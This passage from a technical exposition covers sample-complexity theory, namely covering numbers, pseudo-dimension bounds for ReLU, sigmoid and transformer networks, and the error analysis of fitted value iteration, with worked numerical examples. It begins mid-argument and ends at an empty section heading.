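Setting q = d/(d + 1) turns 1/(1 − q) into d + 1 and q^(−d) into (1 + 1/d)^d, which is less than e. This gives exactly Haussler's bound for yes/no functions.

The region under the graph extends this to real values. Let B = 1, pick a sample point x at random, and pick a number t uniformly between 0 and 1. The pair (x, t) lies under the graph of one function but not the other with probability equal to the average of |f(x) − g(x)|, which is the distance between the two functions. A separated collection of real-valued functions therefore corresponds to an equally separated collection of subgraph rules, and the VC dimension of those rules is the pseudo-dimension. Dividing all functions by B covers other ranges. Szepesvári and Chandak take this route too, but their formula omits the factor d in front of the last logarithm. For B = 1 it should read

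log N(α) ≤ 1 + log(d + 1) + d · log(2e/α).

The bound can be far above the true covering number. For threshold functions at radius 0.0125, it gives about 2,360, although 40 functions are enough. But the exponent d is necessary in general. Haussler showed this by constructing classes of VC dimension d that contain separated collections of at least (1/(2e(α + d/m)))^d members.

### How many records this requires

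Consider the affine functions of one variable, clipped to values between 0 and 1. Their pseudo-dimension is 2. Suppose we want every sample average to be within ε = 0.1 of the true average with probability 95%. The cover then has radius 0.0125, and Haussler's bound gives

e · 3 · (2e/0.0125)² ≈ 1.54 million functions.

The bound in Pollard's inequality, 8 · 1.54 million · exp(−m/12,800), is at most 0.05 when m is at least 12,800 · 19.32, or about 247,000 records.

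Far fewer records are needed. In this example, 185 are enough for the whole class, the same number that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one fixed function. The average of a function with values in [0, 1] equals the probability that it exceeds a level t, averaged over all t between 0 and 1. A clipped affine function exceeds t on a half-line, everywhere or nowhere. So if the share of records in every half-line is within 0.1 of its true probability, every function in the class has a sample average within 0.1 of its true average. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart established in 1990, the probability that the share in some half-line differs from its true probability by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²), the same as Hoeffding's bound for one function.

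The general bound is thus more than 1,300 times too high. Much of the excess comes from the exponent, which is 256 times smaller than in Hoeffding's inequality because the proof repeatedly halves ε and doubles the range of the terms. Even with a single function in the cover, Pollard's inequality would require 65,000 records.

The table gives the number of records required for functions with values in [0, 1] at 95% confidence, but only the growth of this number is informative.

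| Pseudo-dimension | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 247,000 | 1,060,000 |
| 20 | 1,672,000 | 7,398,000 |
| 200 | 15,698,000 | 69,890,000 |

For large d, the required sample size is nearly proportional to d. Halving ε multiplies it by slightly more than four, because the cover also has to be finer.

### From predictions to squared errors

The learning rule compares losses, so uniform convergence has to hold for the class of functions (f(x) − y)², where y is the outcome. If predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

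|(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²| = |f(x) − g(x)| · |f(x) + g(x) − 2y| ≤ 2 |f(x) − g(x)|.

A cover of F with radius α/2 therefore gives a cover of the squared errors with radius α. In the example, halving the radius raises the requirement from 247,000 records to about 265,000. Alternatively, one can bound the pseudo-dimension of the squared errors by 9.41 times that of F, which allows a value of up to 18 here and raises the requirement to about 1.5 million records. Covering numbers work better because changing the radius affects only the logarithm, while a larger pseudo-dimension multiplies it.

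Munos and Szepesvári allow losses of the form |f(x) − g(x)|^p, but they use the covering number of F at the original radius. For p > 1 the radius should be smaller by a factor of p(2V)^(p−1), where V is the largest absolute value the functions take. The correction changes only the logarithmic term in their result.

### Chaining

Pollard's proof needs a cover about as fine as the accuracy to be proved. For an error of order √(d/m), the logarithm of the covering number is of order d · log(m/d), so the error bound is of order √((d/m) · log(m/d)). The extra logarithm arises because the proof uses a very fine cover but treats each function in it as if it could vary over the whole range from 0 to B.

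Chaining uses a series of covers with radii 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Distance is the root-mean-square gap between two functions on the sample, because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the sum of the squared terms. Let f₀, f₁, f₂, … be the functions nearest to f in these covers. Then f equals f₀ plus the sum of the differences f₁ − f₀, f₂ − f₁ and so on. Covers with smaller radii contain more functions, but this is offset by the smaller differences, since fₖ − fₖ₋₁ has size at most 3 · 2^(−k).

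For functions with values in [0, 1], a squared gap is never larger than the gap itself, so Haussler's bound holds for this distance with α² in place of α. The logarithm of the k-th covering number is then of order d · k for k ≥ 1, and the k-th difference contributes an error of order 2^(−k) · √(dk/m). Summed over all k, these errors come to a constant times √(d/m), with no logarithm of m. This requires covering numbers that do not grow with the sample size. If the bound on their logarithm contained d · log m, the error from each difference would include a factor of √(log m).

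*Improved Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan, 2001) shows that a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for failure probability δ, and proves that its general bound is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Chaining improves on Pollard's inequality only in the order of growth. A standard form of chaining bounds the expected value of the largest signed average by 12/√m times the integral of √(log N(α)) over α from 0 to 1, where N(α) is the root-mean-square covering number. For the clipped affine functions, this bound requires about 547,000 records, more than twice as many as Pollard's inequality. With these constants, chaining requires fewer records only when ε is below roughly one millionth.

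### Slow and fast rates

An error of order √(d/m) is called the slow rate. It improves to order d/m, the fast rate, if the loss is the squared error and the class contains the function f⋆ for which f⋆(x) is the average outcome given x. The second condition is called realizability.

The improvement comes from the variance. For a function f, consider how much its squared error on a record exceeds that of f⋆:

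(f(x) − y)² − (f⋆(x) − y)² = (f(x) − f⋆(x)) · (f(x) + f⋆(x) − 2y).

Given x, the average of y is f⋆(x), so the average of the last factor is f(x) − f⋆(x). The average excess is therefore D = E(f − f⋆)², the squared distance between f and f⋆. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the last factor is at most 2 in absolute value and the variance of the excess is at most 4D. If f is nearly as good as f⋆, its excess therefore varies little from record to record, and a modest sample is enough to detect it.

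Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, but Bernstein's inequality uses it. For a fixed f, it bounds the probability that f does at least as well as f⋆ on the sample by exp(−3mD/28). Hoeffding's inequality would give an exponent proportional to mD², which is much smaller when D is small. A union bound over a finite class then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the function f̂ with the smallest sample error satisfies

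E(f̂ − f⋆)² ≤ 28 log(|F|/δ) / (3m).

For a class of 1,000 functions and 95% confidence, an excess error of at most 0.1 requires 925 records, compared with 2,120 under the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. For an excess error of at most 0.01, the numbers are 9,244 and 211,933.

For an infinite class, a cover of radius about 1/m replaces the list of functions, and log|F| becomes a term of order d · log m. In *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove a version of Bernstein's inequality that holds for all functions in a class at once and depends on the class's covering numbers on the sample. They also note that learning the true reward function to within a squared distance of ε takes on the order of d/ε records, up to logarithmic factors.

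Because D is a squared distance, estimating a value to within a root-mean-square error of η requires D = η². This takes on the order of d/η² records at the fast rate and d/η⁴ at the slow one. In Munos and Szepesvári's analysis, which relies on Pollard's inequality, the number of sampled states grows like 1/η⁴ for squared loss. The algorithm also simulates on the order of 1/η² next states per action from each sampled state, so the total number of samples in one round grows like 1/η⁶, up to logarithmic factors.

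The fast rate can also appear when outcomes contain no noise. Li and colleagues bound a relative error, which is the gap between sample and true error divided by their sum plus a small constant ν. Their bound implies that with on the order of (d · log(1/ν) + log(1/δ))/ν records, any function with zero sample error has true error at most ν.

Without realizability, the fast rate can fail even for a class of two constants. Suppose y is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, and the class contains only the constants 0 and 1. The constant 1 has a true error of 0.49 and the constant 0 has a true error of 0.51, so the learner has to decide which value of y is more likely. After 1,000 samples it still picks the wrong constant about 26% of the time, which gives an average estimation error of about 0.005. If the class instead contains all constants between 0 and 1, it is realizable, the learner picks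 the observed share of ones, and the average estimation error is 0.00025, even though both classes have pseudo-dimension 1.

The class of all constants is also convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. For convex classes, the fast rate with squared loss holds even without realizability. The functions that one neural-network architecture can compute do not generally form a convex class, because averaging two networks usually takes a wider network. Fast-rate results for value networks therefore normally have to assume realizability or account for the distance between f⋆ and the class.

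## How large is the pseudo-dimension of a neural network?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier layers, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which maps z to max(0, z). The output unit of a value network usually has no activation function, so its value can be any real number. An architecture fixes the units and their connections, and its function class contains every function it can compute as the weights and biases vary. The pseudo-dimension of this class depends mainly on the activation function, the number of parameters W (weights and biases together) and the number of layers L (hidden layers plus the output layer).

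### The threshold as an extra input

Most research on this question concerns the VC dimension of a network that answers yes when its output is positive. By the subgraph definition, the pseudo-dimension is the VC dimension of the rules "f(x) > t" on pairs (x, t). If a network computes f(x), adding an input t that feeds straight into the output unit with weight −1 gives a network that computes f(x) − t. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, use this to bound the pseudo-dimension by the VC dimension of a network with one more input and one more weight. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *The Dimensions of Neural Networks*, likewise note that pseudo-dimension bounds follow easily from VC bounds.

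The strongest results for ReLU networks come from Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. They state that for a fixed architecture the two dimensions are equal. This is not quite right. Consider a network with one input and one hidden ReLU unit, which computes f(x) = c + v · max(0, wx + b). Every such function only rises or only falls, so its sign changes at most once. The network can shatter two points but not three, and its VC dimension is 2. With thresholds 0, 1 and 2 at the points 1, 2 and 3, however, it realises all eight patterns:

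| Function | Values at 1, 2, 3 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | above, above, above |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | above, above, below |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | above, below, below |
| −1 | −1, −1, −1 | below, below, below |
| 3 · max(0, x − 1) | 0, 3, 6 | below, above, above |
| 3 · max(0, x − 2) | 0, 0, 3 | below, below, above |
| 0.5 + 3 · max(0, x − 2) | 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | above, below, above |
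| 1.5 − 2 · max(0, 2 − x) | −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | below, above, below |

The pseudo-dimension is therefore at least 3. A similar mistake is easy to make with the formula in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025), which equates the pseudo-dimension with the VC dimension of the functions f(x) − r. The formula holds if r is an input that can differ from point to point, but if r is a single number for all points, it fails for the example above, because that class already contains all its own shifts.

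The error does not invalidate the bounds. The pseudo-dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, so lower bounds on the VC dimension also hold for the pseudo-dimension. The upper-bound proofs work by counting sign patterns, and the same method can count patterns of outputs above or below their thresholds.

### Counting patterns layer by layer

The main tool is a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren in 1968. Take m polynomials of degree at most D in n variables, with n ≤ m, and record for each point which polynomials are positive there. The number of different records is at most

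2 · (2emD/n)^n.

For example, 100 lines in the plane are the zero sets of 100 polynomials of degree 1 in two variables. Lines in general position divide the plane into 5,051 regions. The lemma's upper bound is about 148,000, which is loose but still tiny compared with the 2^100 conceivable patterns. As in the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the count grows like a power of m, and here the exponent is the number of variables.

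Bartlett and colleagues apply Warren's lemma with the network's parameters as the variables. They fix m inputs x₁, …, xₘ and thresholds r₁, …, rₘ. In the first hidden layer, the weighted sum that a unit computes for a given input is a polynomial of degree 1 in the parameters. Its sign determines whether the ReLU passes the sum on or outputs zero. The lemma limits the number of these on/off patterns, each of which corresponds to one region of parameter space.

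Inside one region, every first-layer output is either zero or a fixed polynomial. The sums in the next layer multiply these outputs by new weights, so they are polynomials of degree 2, and their signs divide the region into smaller ones. The same step repeats for each layer up to the output unit. In each of the final regions, the network's output on each input is a polynomial of degree at most L in the W parameters, and applying the lemma once more bounds the number of sign patterns of f(xⱼ) − rⱼ. Subtracting the constant threshold rⱼ does not raise the degree, so the bound for the pseudo-dimension is the same as for the VC dimension.

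The total number of patterns is at most the product of the layers' counts. If the network shatters the m inputs, this product must be at least 2^m. The exponents in the product add up to at most LW, so the pseudo-dimension is at most of order WL log W. Earlier bounds were of order W² and WL log W + WL².

The bound depends on the depth L because the sums in a layer depend on the parameters of all earlier layers. A parameter in the first layer appears in the exponent of every layer, while a parameter of the output unit appears only once. Bartlett and colleagues therefore replace L in their sharper bound with an average depth, which is close to L when most parameters are near the input and close to 1 when most are near the output.

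### A value network with 4,545 parameters

Consider a network that estimates the value of a state described by four numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole balanced on it. The network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and one output. The first hidden layer has 4 · 64 + 64 = 320 parameters, the second has 64 · 64 + 64 = 4,160, and the output unit has 65, so W = 4,545 and L = 3.

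With m inputs, the first layer gives 64m polynomials of degree 1 in 320 variables. The second gives 64m polynomials of degree 2 in 4,480 variables, and the output gives m polynomials of degree 3 in 4,545 variables. Shattering m inputs thus requires

2^m ≤ 2 (2e · 64m / 320)^320 · 2 (2e · 128m / 4,480)^4,480 · 2 (2e · 3m / 4,545)^4,545.

This fails once m exceeds about 107,250. Bartlett and colleagues simplify the condition to a formula that one can evaluate directly. For ReLU networks it is

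L + S · log₂(4eR · log₂(2eR)),

where S = 320 + 4,480 + 4,545 = 9,345 is the sum of the exponents, and R = 1 · 64 + 2 · 64 + 3 · 1 = 195 adds up the number of units in each layer times the layer's position. The result is about 134,376, some 30 times the number of parameters, and at that value Pollard's inequality requires over ten billion records for ε = 0.1.

The average depth here is 9,345/4,545, or about 2.06. If the state had 1,000 coordinates, 94% of the parameters would be in the first layer and the average depth would be 2.94.

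A network for action values usually has one output per action. With two actions it has 4,610 parameters, and the formula gives a bound of about 135,300 for the class of Q-functions on state-action pairs. Counting patterns directly also works well for the maximum over actions. The pattern of max Q(s, a) on m states depends only on the signs of 2m polynomials of degree 3, so R rises to 198 and the bound for the state values is about 135,500. The general rule for the best of k action values uses only the network's pseudo-dimension and would give about 661,000.

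The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues applies only to specially built architectures, so it doesn't establish how close these figures are to the true pseudo-dimension of the network here. A direct construction shows that this pseudo-dimension is at least 4,096.

Take the 4,096 inputs whose first two coordinates are whole numbers u and i from 1 to 64, with the other two coordinates at zero. Let one unit in the first hidden layer output i, and let the other 63 output max(0, u − 1), max(0, u − 2), …, max(0, u − 63). A weighted sum of these 63 outputs plus a constant can take any 64 values at u = 1, …, 64. Unit j of the second hidden layer can therefore compute

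max(0, gⱼ(u) + 6(i − j))

for any function gⱼ on those 64 numbers. If gⱼ stays between 1 and 5, the unit is off whenever i < j. The output unit adds up all 64 units with weight 1, which gives

3i(i − 1) + g₁(u) + … + gᵢ(u).

Let the threshold for all inputs with second coordinate i be 3i². For any pattern, we can choose the functions one after another so that g₁(u) + … + gᵢ(u) equals 3i + 1 where the pattern has "above" and 3i − 1 where it has "below". Each gⱼ(u) is then between 1 and 5, as the construction requires, and the network outputs 3i² + 1 or 3i² − 1. No weight is larger than 8.

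The pseudo-dimension of the value network thus lies between 4,096 and 107,250. The lower bound is about 90% of the parameter count, so that count is at least a fair guide to the pseudo-dimension's order of magnitude here.

### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Some deep networks have a pseudo-dimension far above their number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for W and L in the relevant range there is a ReLU network with a VC dimension of order at least WL log(W/L). Their proof uses bit extraction, which stores many labels in the binary digits of one weight and uses the depth of the network to read them out. They refine this technique from a 1998 paper by Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir.

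The inputs to shatter are the n · m pairs (i, j), with i from 1 to n and j from 1 to m. The network receives each index as a list of zeros with a single one at the position given by the index. For any labeling of the pairs, the weight aᵢ stores the m labels for i as its binary digits. If m = 4 and the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, the weight is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. A single unit can select aᵢ, because the weighted sum of the list for i is aᵢ.

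The network then has to find digit j. The leading digit is 1 exactly when the number is at least 1/2. Doubling the number and subtracting the digit moves the next digit to the front:

| Number | Leading digit | Twice the number minus the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so they cannot jump from 0 to 1 at 1/2. But a number with four binary digits is either at most 7/16 or at least 1/2, so a steep ramp from 0 to 1 between these two values has the same effect as a jump. The last layers use the list for j to pick out one of the digits.

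If each step reads one digit, a network with L layers can read on the order of L digits, and n can be of order W, which gives a lower bound of order WL. Bartlett and colleagues read r digits per step by testing which of 2^r equal intervals contains the number. This takes more units but fewer layers. To shatter a million inputs with n = 10,000 and m = 100, reading one digit at a time requires 13,202 parameters and 503 layers, while reading five at a time requires 20,882 parameters and 103 layers. When r is about half of log₂(W/L), the parameter count stays of order W despite the extra units, and reading r digits per step adds the logarithm to the lower bound.

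Bit extraction cannot give a better bound than this. To read the last of m binary digits, a network must separate odd from even numbers between 0 and 2^m − 1, so its output must alternate 2^m − 1 times. Bartlett and colleagues show that a piecewise linear network can do this only if m is at most of order L log(W/L), because each layer can multiply the number of linear pieces by only a limited factor.

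The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only in their logarithmic factors, which are log W and log(W/L) respectively. These factors have the same order unless L is nearly as large as W, and in practical networks L is much smaller than W.

Bartlett and colleagues also give a bound of order WU, where U is the number of non-linear units. They prove it by writing the sign of the output as one logical formula made of polynomial inequalities. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with U, but only its logarithm matters in the 1995 theorem of Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum that they then apply. Some networks that read one digit at a time have a pseudo-dimension of this order. For the value network, the explicit version of the bound is about 1.97 million, 15 times the layer-by-layer bound. It is better only for deep networks with few units per layer.

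### Other activation functions

The same counting argument explains why the activation function matters so much. The table gives orders of growth.

| Activation function | Upper bound | Lower bound for some networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | number of inputs + 1 | number of inputs + 1 |
| Piecewise constant, such as a step from 0 to 1 | W log W | W log W |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | WL log W, also WU | WL log(W/L), also WU |
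| Piecewise polynomial, such as the square of a ReLU | WL² + WL log W, also WU | WL log(W/L) |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | W²U² | W² |
| Sine | none | infinite |

Anthony and Bartlett point out that a network with linear units computes an affine function of its inputs, however many layers it has. If every ReLU in the value network were replaced by a linear unit, the network would have a pseudo-dimension of 5 despite its 4,545 parameters.

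With step functions, the outputs of a layer are constant within each region of parameter space, so the sums in the next layer depend only on that layer's own parameters. Each parameter therefore appears in just one exponent, and the bound does not depend on depth. With activation functions of degree 2 or more, the degree of the polynomials can at least double with every layer. The logarithm of the degree is then of order L, which adds a WL² term to the bound. Researchers have not closed the gap to the lower bound in this case, and bit extraction cannot close it.

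Warren's lemma does not apply to sigmoid networks because they are not piecewise polynomial. In 1997, Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre used Askold Khovanskii's theorem on equations that contain both polynomials and exponentials to bound the VC dimension of these networks. The logarithm of Khovanskii's bound contains the term q²/2, where q is the number of exponentials. The argument considers up to W equations with one exponential per unit, so q is of order WU and the VC dimension is at most of order W²U². *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists the result in this form.

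For the value network, W²U² is about 340 billion, compared with about 107,000 for ReLU units. The same bound holds for the many value networks in control tasks that use tanh, since a tanh network becomes a sigmoid network after a change of parameters. Swapping ReLU for tanh seems unlikely to make a small network millions of times more flexible, so the large number probably reflects the method of proof. Nobody has shown this, however, and some sigmoid networks have a pseudo-dimension of order W², which is more than a ReLU network with few layers can reach.

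The sine function has no bound at all, as the one-parameter class sin(ωt) shows. A network needs an activation function that cannot oscillate forever.

### Bounded weights and limited precision

The networks that come near the upper bound for ReLU need very precise weights. The example with m = 100 stores 100 binary digits in a weight, while a standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits. A class of N functions can shatter at most log₂ N points, so a network with W parameters of b bits each has a pseudo-dimension of at most bW. For the value network, this bound is 145,440 with 32-bit parameters, 72,720 with 16-bit parameters and 36,360 with 8-bit parameters. Only the last two are lower than the bound for arbitrary real parameters.

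Limits on the size of the weights do not help the pseudo-dimension in the same direct way, but they do help covering numbers. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, give upper and lower bounds for these that match up to a constant factor. For networks with L layers of width N, weights of size at most B and inputs between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the covering number at radius ε has the order

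N²L · ( L log(N + 1) + L log B + log(1/ε) ).

N²L is roughly the number of parameters, W. The upper bound comes from rounding the parameters. If two networks of the same shape differ by at most η in every parameter, their outputs differ by at most L(N + 1)^L · B^(L−1) · η. Rounding every parameter to a fine enough grid therefore gives a cover, and its size is the number of grid points per parameter raised to the power W.

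In the value network with weights of size at most 1, an output error of 0.01 requires a grid spacing of 2^(−27). Each parameter then has about 2^28 possible values, and the base-2 logarithm of the covering number is at most about 127,000. With weights up to 10, this bound rises to about 170,000. For outputs clipped to [0, 1], Haussler's bound with a pseudo-dimension of 107,250 gives about 975,000 at the same radius of 0.01.

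Haussler's bound multiplies the whole pseudo-dimension, which already contains the factor L log W, by log(1/ε), where ε is the accuracy. Ou and Bölcskei's bound instead adds log(1/ε) to L log W, so each further binary digit of accuracy adds about one bit per parameter. Their cover is also close to every function at all inputs, not just on average over a sample. However, their bound requires an assumption about the weights that the training algorithm has to respect.

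Without a limit on the weights, the covering number of the class is infinite, since the outputs can be arbitrarily large. Ou and Bölcskei show that clipping the outputs makes it finite. For clipped outputs, their proof uses the fat-shattering dimension and the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, and gives a result of the product form, of order N²L² · log(NL) · log(1/ε).

For networks whose weights have a fixed number of bits, Ou and Bölcskei find that the covering number behaves at large radii as it does for real-valued weights. Below a certain radius, it stops growing as the radius shrinks, because the cover already contains every network in the class. They also treat sparse networks, in which only s weights are nonzero. For these, s replaces N²L in front of the logarithm, but the upper and lower bounds differ slightly inside the logarithm.

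### Finiteness for almost every architecture

Modern networks contain many components that the bounds above leave out, such as smooth activation functions, normalisation and attention. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove that networks with these components still have finite pseudo-dimension if they are definable in an o-minimal structure. An o-minimal structure is a family of sets, closed under operations such as union, complement and projection, in which every set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. The family generated by polynomials and the exponential function is o-minimal, but a family that includes the sine function on the whole real line is not, because the zeros of sine are infinitely many separate points.

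If every component of a network belongs to such a family, so does the network as a joint function of its inputs and parameters. Kratsios and colleagues show that the network then produces at most C · m^W patterns on m points, where the constant C depends on the architecture. Since 2^m eventually exceeds this bound, the VC dimension is finite. The threshold enters as an extra input, as before, so the pseudo-dimension is also finite, however large the parameters are.

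The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, graph networks, and transformers with a fixed sequence length. It gives no usable number because C is unknown. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish between standard architectures.

The loss function also has to belong to the family. Kratsios and colleagues give the example of the functions ax with a between 0 and 2π. This class has pseudo-dimension 1, but under the loss (sin(y) + 1)/2, the class of losses can have infinite pseudo-dimension. The squared error does not cause this problem.

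### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process a sequence of T items and apply the same parameters at every position. In an attention layer, each position computes a score for the other positions and takes a weighted average of their contents. Softmax attention, the usual kind, makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Hard attention uses only the items with the highest score.

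In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study transformers with hard attention and ReLU units. For W parameters, L layers and sequence length T, they prove an upper bound of order WL log(TW) on the VC dimension and a lower bound of order WL log(TW/L). The proof counts patterns layer by layer, with additional polynomials for the comparisons between attention scores. For each position, a head compares the scores of all pairs of positions, which gives on the order of T³ comparisons per head and input. The upper bound grows only logarithmically with the number of polynomials, so sequence length has little effect. With a billion parameters, increasing the sequence length from a thousand to a million raises the upper bound by about 25%.

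The proof of the lower bound uses a technique related to bit extraction. The input sequence lists all combinations of about log₂ T labels, and one attention step looks up the combination that the parameters specify. A single lookup thus yields about log₂ T labels, which a ReLU layer would have to extract from the digits of a weight.

Softmax attention raises the same difficulties as the sigmoid. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) shows that transformers of a fixed architecture have finite pseudo-dimension even with unbounded inputs and parameters, where the usual covering-number argument fails. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a fixed architecture and sequences of length n, the VC dimension is of order at most n⁴. Attention computes on the order of n² exponentials,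 one per pair of positions, and the bound from Khovanskii's theorem grows with the square of that number. A bound of the same order holds for the pseudo-dimension, because treating the threshold as an extra input does not change the number of exponentials.

Dooley and colleagues prove a lower bound of order n. They construct a transformer that can give any chosen answer for each possible number of ones in a string of n zeros and ones, provided that the vectors marking the positions can depend on the chosen answers. A set of n + 1 strings, one for each possible count, is therefore shattered. The true growth lies between n and n⁴. At a sequence length of 1,000 these differ by a factor of a billion, so the bounds give no practical estimate for a value function built on a softmax transformer.

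## How does it bound the error of fitted value iteration?

Uniform convergence and a bound on the network's pseudo-dimension control the error of one regression. Fitted value iteration solves a new regression in every round, using the estimate from the previous round, so a bound on the final policy must also account for how errors carry over from round to round. Munos and Szepesvári derive such a bound for a learner with a simulator.

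### The algorithm

The learner picks a function class F and a distribution μ over states, and starts from some V₀ in F. Each round turns the current estimate Vₖ into the next one:

1. Draw N states X₁, …, X_N from μ.
2. For every sampled state and every action, simulate M next steps. Each gives a reward R and a next state Y.
3. For each action, average R + γVₖ(Y) over its M steps. The highest of these averages is the target V̂(Xᵢ).
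4. Let Vₖ₊₁ be the function f in F with the smallest sum of |f(Xᵢ) − V̂(Xᵢ)|^p. The user chooses p ≥ 1, and p = 2 gives least squares.

After K rounds, the agent acts greedily with respect to V_K. Since V_K assigns values only to states, the agent has to look one step ahead to compare actions. If it also uses simulation for this step, the main term of the bound doubles.

### Why this is not ordinary regression

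Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome at an input. Here the quantity to estimate is TVₖ(x), the highest of the actions' expected values, and the average target is too high. Suppose two actions in some state both have an expected value of 0, and each simulated step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. With M = 1 step per action, the target is +1 unless both steps give −1, so it averages 1/2 instead of 0. With M = 100 the average is about 0.056, and with M = 10,000 about 0.0056. Sampling more states does not reduce this bias, because it is present at each state.

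Fitted Q-iteration avoids this problem. It fits a function of state and action, and its target is r + γ · max Qₖ(s′, a′) for a single next state s′. The maximum is inside the average, as in the Bellman operator, so the average target equals TQₖ(s, a) and M = 1 is enough. But the function class has to represent the values of all actions, and Munos and Szepesvári expect this to increase the pseudo-dimension in the bound by a factor equal to the number of actions.

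The targets also depend on the last fitted function, Vₖ, which came from data. If the learner draws a new sample in every round, Vₖ is independent of that sample, and the analysis can treat Vₖ as fixed.

### The error of one round

Let ‖g‖ be the p-th root of the average of |g|^p under μ, and suppose all functions in F lie between −Vmax and Vmax. Let V be a fixed function with the same limits and V′ the result of one round that starts from V. Lemma 1 of Munos and Szepesvári states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

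‖V′ − TV‖ ≤ (distance from TV to the nearest function in F) + ε,

provided that

N > 128 · (8Vmax/ε)^(2p) · log(32N₀/δ) and

M > 8(R + γVmax)²/ε² · log(8N|A|/δ).

Here R is the largest absolute reward, |A| is the number of actions, and N₀ is the expected covering number of F at radius (ε/4)^p/8.

The proof bounds the error of V′ by that of f⋆, the best function in F, in five steps. First, the error of V′ under μ is close to its error on the N sampled states, by Pollard's inequality. Second, its distance to TV on these states is close to its distance to the targets, by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all states and actions. Third, V′ fits the targets at least as well as f⋆ does, by definition. The last two steps repeat the first two in reverse order for f⋆. Each step adds ε/4 to the bound except the third, which adds nothing.

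Take p = 1, a class with pseudo-dimension 10, values in [−1, 1], ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The covering radius is 0.003125, and Haussler's bound for a range of length 2 gives

log N₀ ≤ 1 + log 11 + 10 · log(4e/0.003125) ≈ 84.9.

Adding log(32/0.05) ≈ 6.5 and multiplying by 128 · 80² = 819,200 gives N ≈ 74.9 million sampled states.

If the simulated values can be negative, M has to be four times as large as the formula gives. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if these values spanned an interval of length R + γVmax, but the interval is then twice as long. With γ = 0.9, two actions and rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, the corrected M is about 76,500, so one round takes more than 11 trillion simulated steps. For p = 2, N alone rises to about 6.7 · 10¹¹, because the accuracy enters its formula to the fourth power.

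### From the errors of single rounds to the policy's loss

Let εₖ = TVₖ − Vₖ₊₁ be the fitting error of round k. The maximum in T makes it hard to follow errors through the operator directly, so Munos and Szepesvári replace T with averages under fixed policies. An optimal policy π⋆ applied to Vₖ gives at most TVₖ, and therefore

V⋆ − Vₖ₊₁ ≤ γP⋆(V⋆ − Vₖ) + εₖ,

where P⋆ averages a function over the next state under π⋆. The greedy policy for Vₖ gives a matching lower bound. The error at a state thus consists of the new fitting error and γ times the average error of the previous round at the next state. Unrolling this over the rounds shows that V_K contains the fitting error from m rounds earlier, discounted by γ^m and averaged over the states that some sequence of policies reaches after m steps.

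The regression makes εₖ small on average under μ, but these later states have other distributions. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states, and let c(m) be the largest factor by which any sequence of m policies can make a state more likely than it is under μ. The concentrability coefficient is the weighted average

C = (1 − γ)² · Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m ≥ 1.

The weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9 they centre on m = 19.

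In the corridor, suppose the agent starts in the left cell and μ gives each of the three cells probability 1/3. The agent can always stay in the left cell with certainty, so c(m) = 3 for every m, and C = 3. If μ gives the middle cell a probability of only 1%, C is 100, and if μ leaves that cell out, C is infinite. Random transitions can keep C smaller by preventing any policy from concentrating on a few states. The definition of C covers every policy, including bad ones. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) points out that C can therefore be exponentially large even when the data cover the good policies well.

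The last step is from V_K to the greedy policy, which can lose a little at every time step because V_K is wrong. Altogether, the policy's loss under ρ is at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² · C^(1/p) · (largest ‖εₖ‖ over all rounds)

plus a remainder that shrinks like γ^(K/p). One factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the sum over rounds and the other from the sum over time steps. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 180, and with γ = 0.99 it is 19,800. For p = 1, γ = 0.9 and values in [−1, 1], 78 rounds bring the remainder below 0.01.

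These factors greatly increase the sample size. With γ = 0.9, p = 1 and C = 3, a fitting error of ε can cause a loss of 540ε. To limit this part of the loss to 0.1, the learner needs an ε of about 0.0002 instead of 0.1, which multiplies the 75 million states by at least 540² = 291,600.

### The inherent Bellman error

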